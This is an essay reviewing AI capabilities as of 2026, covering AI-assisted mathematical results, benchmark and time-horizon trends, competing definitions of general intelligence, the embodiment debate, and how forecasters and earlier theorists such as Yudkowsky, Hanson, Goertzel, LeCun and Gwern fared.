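Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a decisive idea near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An internal OpenAI model had also settled another million-dollar problem in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion are "fatally flawed",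 in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Claude did more of the work on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and a branch of computer science had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the interest is theoretical. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. It modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it performs only the necessary operations. Claude found this new use for an existing method after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches,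 using other algebraic identities, without success.

AI has also progressed outside mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model got 8 per cent right. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 74.2 per cent, though with tools, so part of the gain may come from looking things up and running calculations. The same page lists 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as product designs and animations. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when that test appeared in October 2025. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions about world events, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

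METR measures how long a task an AI system can manage. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is how long a task takes a person, the chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people just under seven hours, and 20 per cent of those that take 108 hours. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

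The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in the estimates of those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model can raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

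### Uneven abilities

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, but cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated similarly.

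Real work is harder for AI systems than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark scores and compared them with companies' published figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This fits OpenAI's report that its agents finished 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October. A horizon of a few hours in a real company is still remarkable for a machine, but it is much shorter than 27 hours. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, while a colleague's request often depends on months of shared background.

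People acquire that background by learning on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to rely on notes. Notes are adequate for a client's address or a rule about file names, but they are a poorer substitute for a skill that someone has practised and can't put into words.

People also learn from far fewer words. Organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the child's advantage a little, because children start with brains shaped by evolution and also see, touch and hear the things people talk about. The model also ends up with far more facts than any child, but a person can still learn a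 trade from far fewer than a trillion words.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning directly by putting players into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Ordinary people could finish the games, but the leading models at the time scored below 1 per cent. The scoring is severe because it squares the ratio of human moves to the machine's moves, so a system that takes ten times as many moves as a person to complete a level earns 1 per cent for it, rather than 10. The launch figure predates several generations of models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. The test is good evidence of a weakness in the models of early 2026, but it reveals little about their successors.

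### The same systems, different verdicts

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and scored each out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories and full marks for mathematics, so greater mathematical ability could not have raised its total.

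The verdict depends on how one combines the scores. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth gets 90 per cent by simple addition, but zero if one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root (the geometric mean). Addition suits abilities that can substitute for one another, while multiplication suits abilities that are all indispensable. Long-term memory is somewhere in between, because someone who can't form new memories can still reason very well but would struggle to hold most jobs.

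Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They argue that no non-arbitrary formula reduces this ability to one number, and so reject the idea of a single scale. They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. Their view seems right, and it means that a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a brilliant exam result prove that it can do anything else.

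Other definitions give fairly clear but opposite answers. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They wrote that a general intelligence need not be perfect or resemble a human, and that no individual person can do everything. OpenAI's charter instead requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Finishing 41 per cent of a set of freelance projects falls short of that, and the set doesn't include jobs such as nursing and plumbing. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. By that definition, a model is less intelligent if it needs more training text to gain the same skills.

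The best current systems have considerable general intelligence, and Chen and Belkin's group are right that perfection should not be required. But "human-level" was supposed to mean performing about as well as people across about as wide a range of tasks, and systems that cannot yet do most jobs or keep learning from doing them do not meet that standard. They are near enough to the edge of the region that people who agree on all the facts can reasonably disagree about whether they are inside it.

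### Does a mind need a body?

LeCun made an unusually testable claim in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, models could correctly answer what happens to the object. People had written about his example by then, so new variations are a fairer test. Models could handle many of those too, apparently because text contains a lot of indirect evidence about how objects on tables behave.

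More careful research had found signs of this. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They showed it a few small grids made of characters, each with a word such as "left" describing a position. The largest version could often then use related words such as "right" correctly, even when the researchers had rotated all the directions. It could not have done this just by remembering where people usually say "left". It had learned something like the structure of space from text, and the few examples let it apply that structure to the grids.

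General-purpose models now do fairly well at controlling simulated robots. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test called RoboDojo Sim, compared with 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A simulator leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle. If abstract thought had to grow out of bodily skill, one would expect machines to master handling objects before number theory, but they have done the reverse.

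LeCun's present case for learning from the physical world is about quantity. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is more than the text behind a typical large language model. He concludes that text alone is too thin a diet. The weakness of this argument is that people who are blind from birth get none of those bytes and think perfectly well. They do have touch, sound and movement, so their example doesn't show that a mind could do without the physical world altogether, but it does show that intelligence doesn't depend on the number of bytes.

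The world models that LeCun favours have had some successes. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of an action. His former group at Meta trained one called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen and pick up and place unfamiliar objects, succeeding in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of attempts. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer 4 learned the video game Minecraft from recordings and then practised only in its own simulation of the game. It sometimes obtained diamonds, which take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having played the real game. Both results support LeCun's view that it is worth learning to predict the physical world. They give little support to the view that a learner needs a body, since both systems learned mostly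 from recordings.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton make a better argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that imitating people can't take a machine far beyond what people know, and that the machine must act and learn from the consequences. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated another hundred million through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. The systems that produced this year's mathematical results also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Robots benefit from practice with a real body too. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its model learn from its own attempts had more than doubled its speed on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso.

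AlphaProof has no body, though. It acts on a proof checker, as coding agents act on a computer's files. So the evidence counts strongly against the claim that general intelligence needs a body, but hardly at all against the claim that it needs to learn from its own actions. Goertzel allowed virtual worlds from the start, so his position fits the evidence better than LeCun's 2022 position does, although a coding agent's training has little in common with the childhood Goertzel had in mind.

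### How the forecasters did

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in 6 months, a good guess was 6 to 18. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

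Cotra (2026) had a similar experience, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from 5, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed, but her January guess may have been better than she thought in March.

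*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting that AI systems would take over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. Naam finds a much larger gap, with the scenario's horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from real work. Forecasters can underestimate how well systems will do on benchmarks while overestimating how well they will do office work.

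The older dispute can only be tested with forecasts made before language models worked, which rules out all of these. At the end of 2011, Legg gave 2028 as his mean estimate for human-level AI and 2025 as the most likely year. In 2012, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the previous 20 years. They usually answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, and at that rate the rest would take two to four centuries. Legg's forecast isn't settled yet, but it already looks far better than Hanson's.

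### Scoring the older views

The best early spokesman for the scaling view is probably the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. He argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that if engineers kept enlarging simple networks and giving them more data, increasingly sophisticated abilities would emerge without anyone designing them. On the theory-first side, Deutsch had compared expecting to create an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough.

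| View | What it implied | What happened | How clear it was beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-first: Yudkowsky, 2008 | Big computers and existing neural network methods would probably disappoint | Large networks became the most capable systems | Hedged, with no date or task |
| Theory-first: Deutsch, 2012 | No AGI without a new philosophical idea | Broad ability without one, though people dispute whether it is AGI | Clear about the method, vague about the test |
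| Goertzel, on theory | A partial theory plus learning can be enough | Correct so far, by a route he didn't favour | Clear, but hard to refute |
| Goertzel, on design | A system centred on a language model won't reach human level | Such systems have come close, with gaps in memory and learning | Clear and still open |
| Hanson, 2008 | Inherited content matters more than new architecture | Human text supplied most of the information | Fairly clear, but he expected it to take centuries |
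| Scaling: Gwern, 2020 | Larger networks and more data bring new abilities | They did, with help from reinforcement learning and tools | Clear about direction, silent on which abilities |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table | Models learned it within about a year | Very clear |

Gwern's predictions held up best, but they were also the easiest to make. By May 2020 OpenAI had published scaling laws and GPT-3, whereas Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing before anyone had trained a deep network to recognise photographs well. A correct forecast in 2008 would have deserved much more credit.

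Hanson's predictions are the hardest to score. In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero supported him against Hanson, because a simple architecture had reached superhuman play at Go without human games or any other inherited content. That was fair for Go, but the more general systems that came later needed an enormous amount of inherited content, as Hanson had expected. Yet they absorbed it through one fairly uniform network that learned to predict text, which is close to what Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy". Neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have foreseen that systems would combine a simple learning method with so much inherited content.

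### What each side can still say

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their main worry has come true, because companies have grown systems that nobody understands. The problem extends to what these systems produce, since written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and Torres notes that the computer checks don't explain the proof. This is a serious point about safety, but in making it they would give up the claim that theory must come before capability.

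A theory-first writer could reply more strongly that language models learned from human writing, so they don't show that engineers could have found intelligence from nothing. That is true, but engineers never had to start from nothing, because the text was available and they could use it with very little theory of the minds that wrote it.

In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch on stage in Berlin whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it, and Deutsch said he would. The results of 2026 partly meet that standard, but Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis because it had attracted him since his student days, and he guided much of the search. A model that chose its own deep question and explained its answer would be a fairer test of Deutsch's view than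 one that solved another problem from a list.

Goertzel can say that the remaining gaps are roughly where he expected them. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argued that gradually improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AGI, because many of their weaknesses came from their basic architecture. He thought they might form part of a larger system, and in August 2025 he was still developing Hyperon on that basis. Current models' weak long-term memory fits his diagnosis. However, he also listed the complex, multi-step reasoning that original science requires as a weakness, and the 3SUM algorithm is some evidence against that part of his argument.

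He could reply that the systems doing this work are no longer plain language models. They write notes, run programs, search the web and send proofs to a checker, which looks a little like his cognitive synergy. A proof checker can't propose steps, for example, but it can catch mistakes in the steps a language model proposes, so each helps where the other is stuck. This is a reasonable point, but engineers got these benefits by connecting ordinary software to one large network, without the shared internal format he thought necessary. How they eventually close the memory gap should help settle the matter. His case for separately designed memories will be very weak if a network learns to retain lasting skills simply through more or different training. If that instead takes a purpose-built memory that works closely with the network's reasoning, he will have been right about something that proponents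 of scaling missed.
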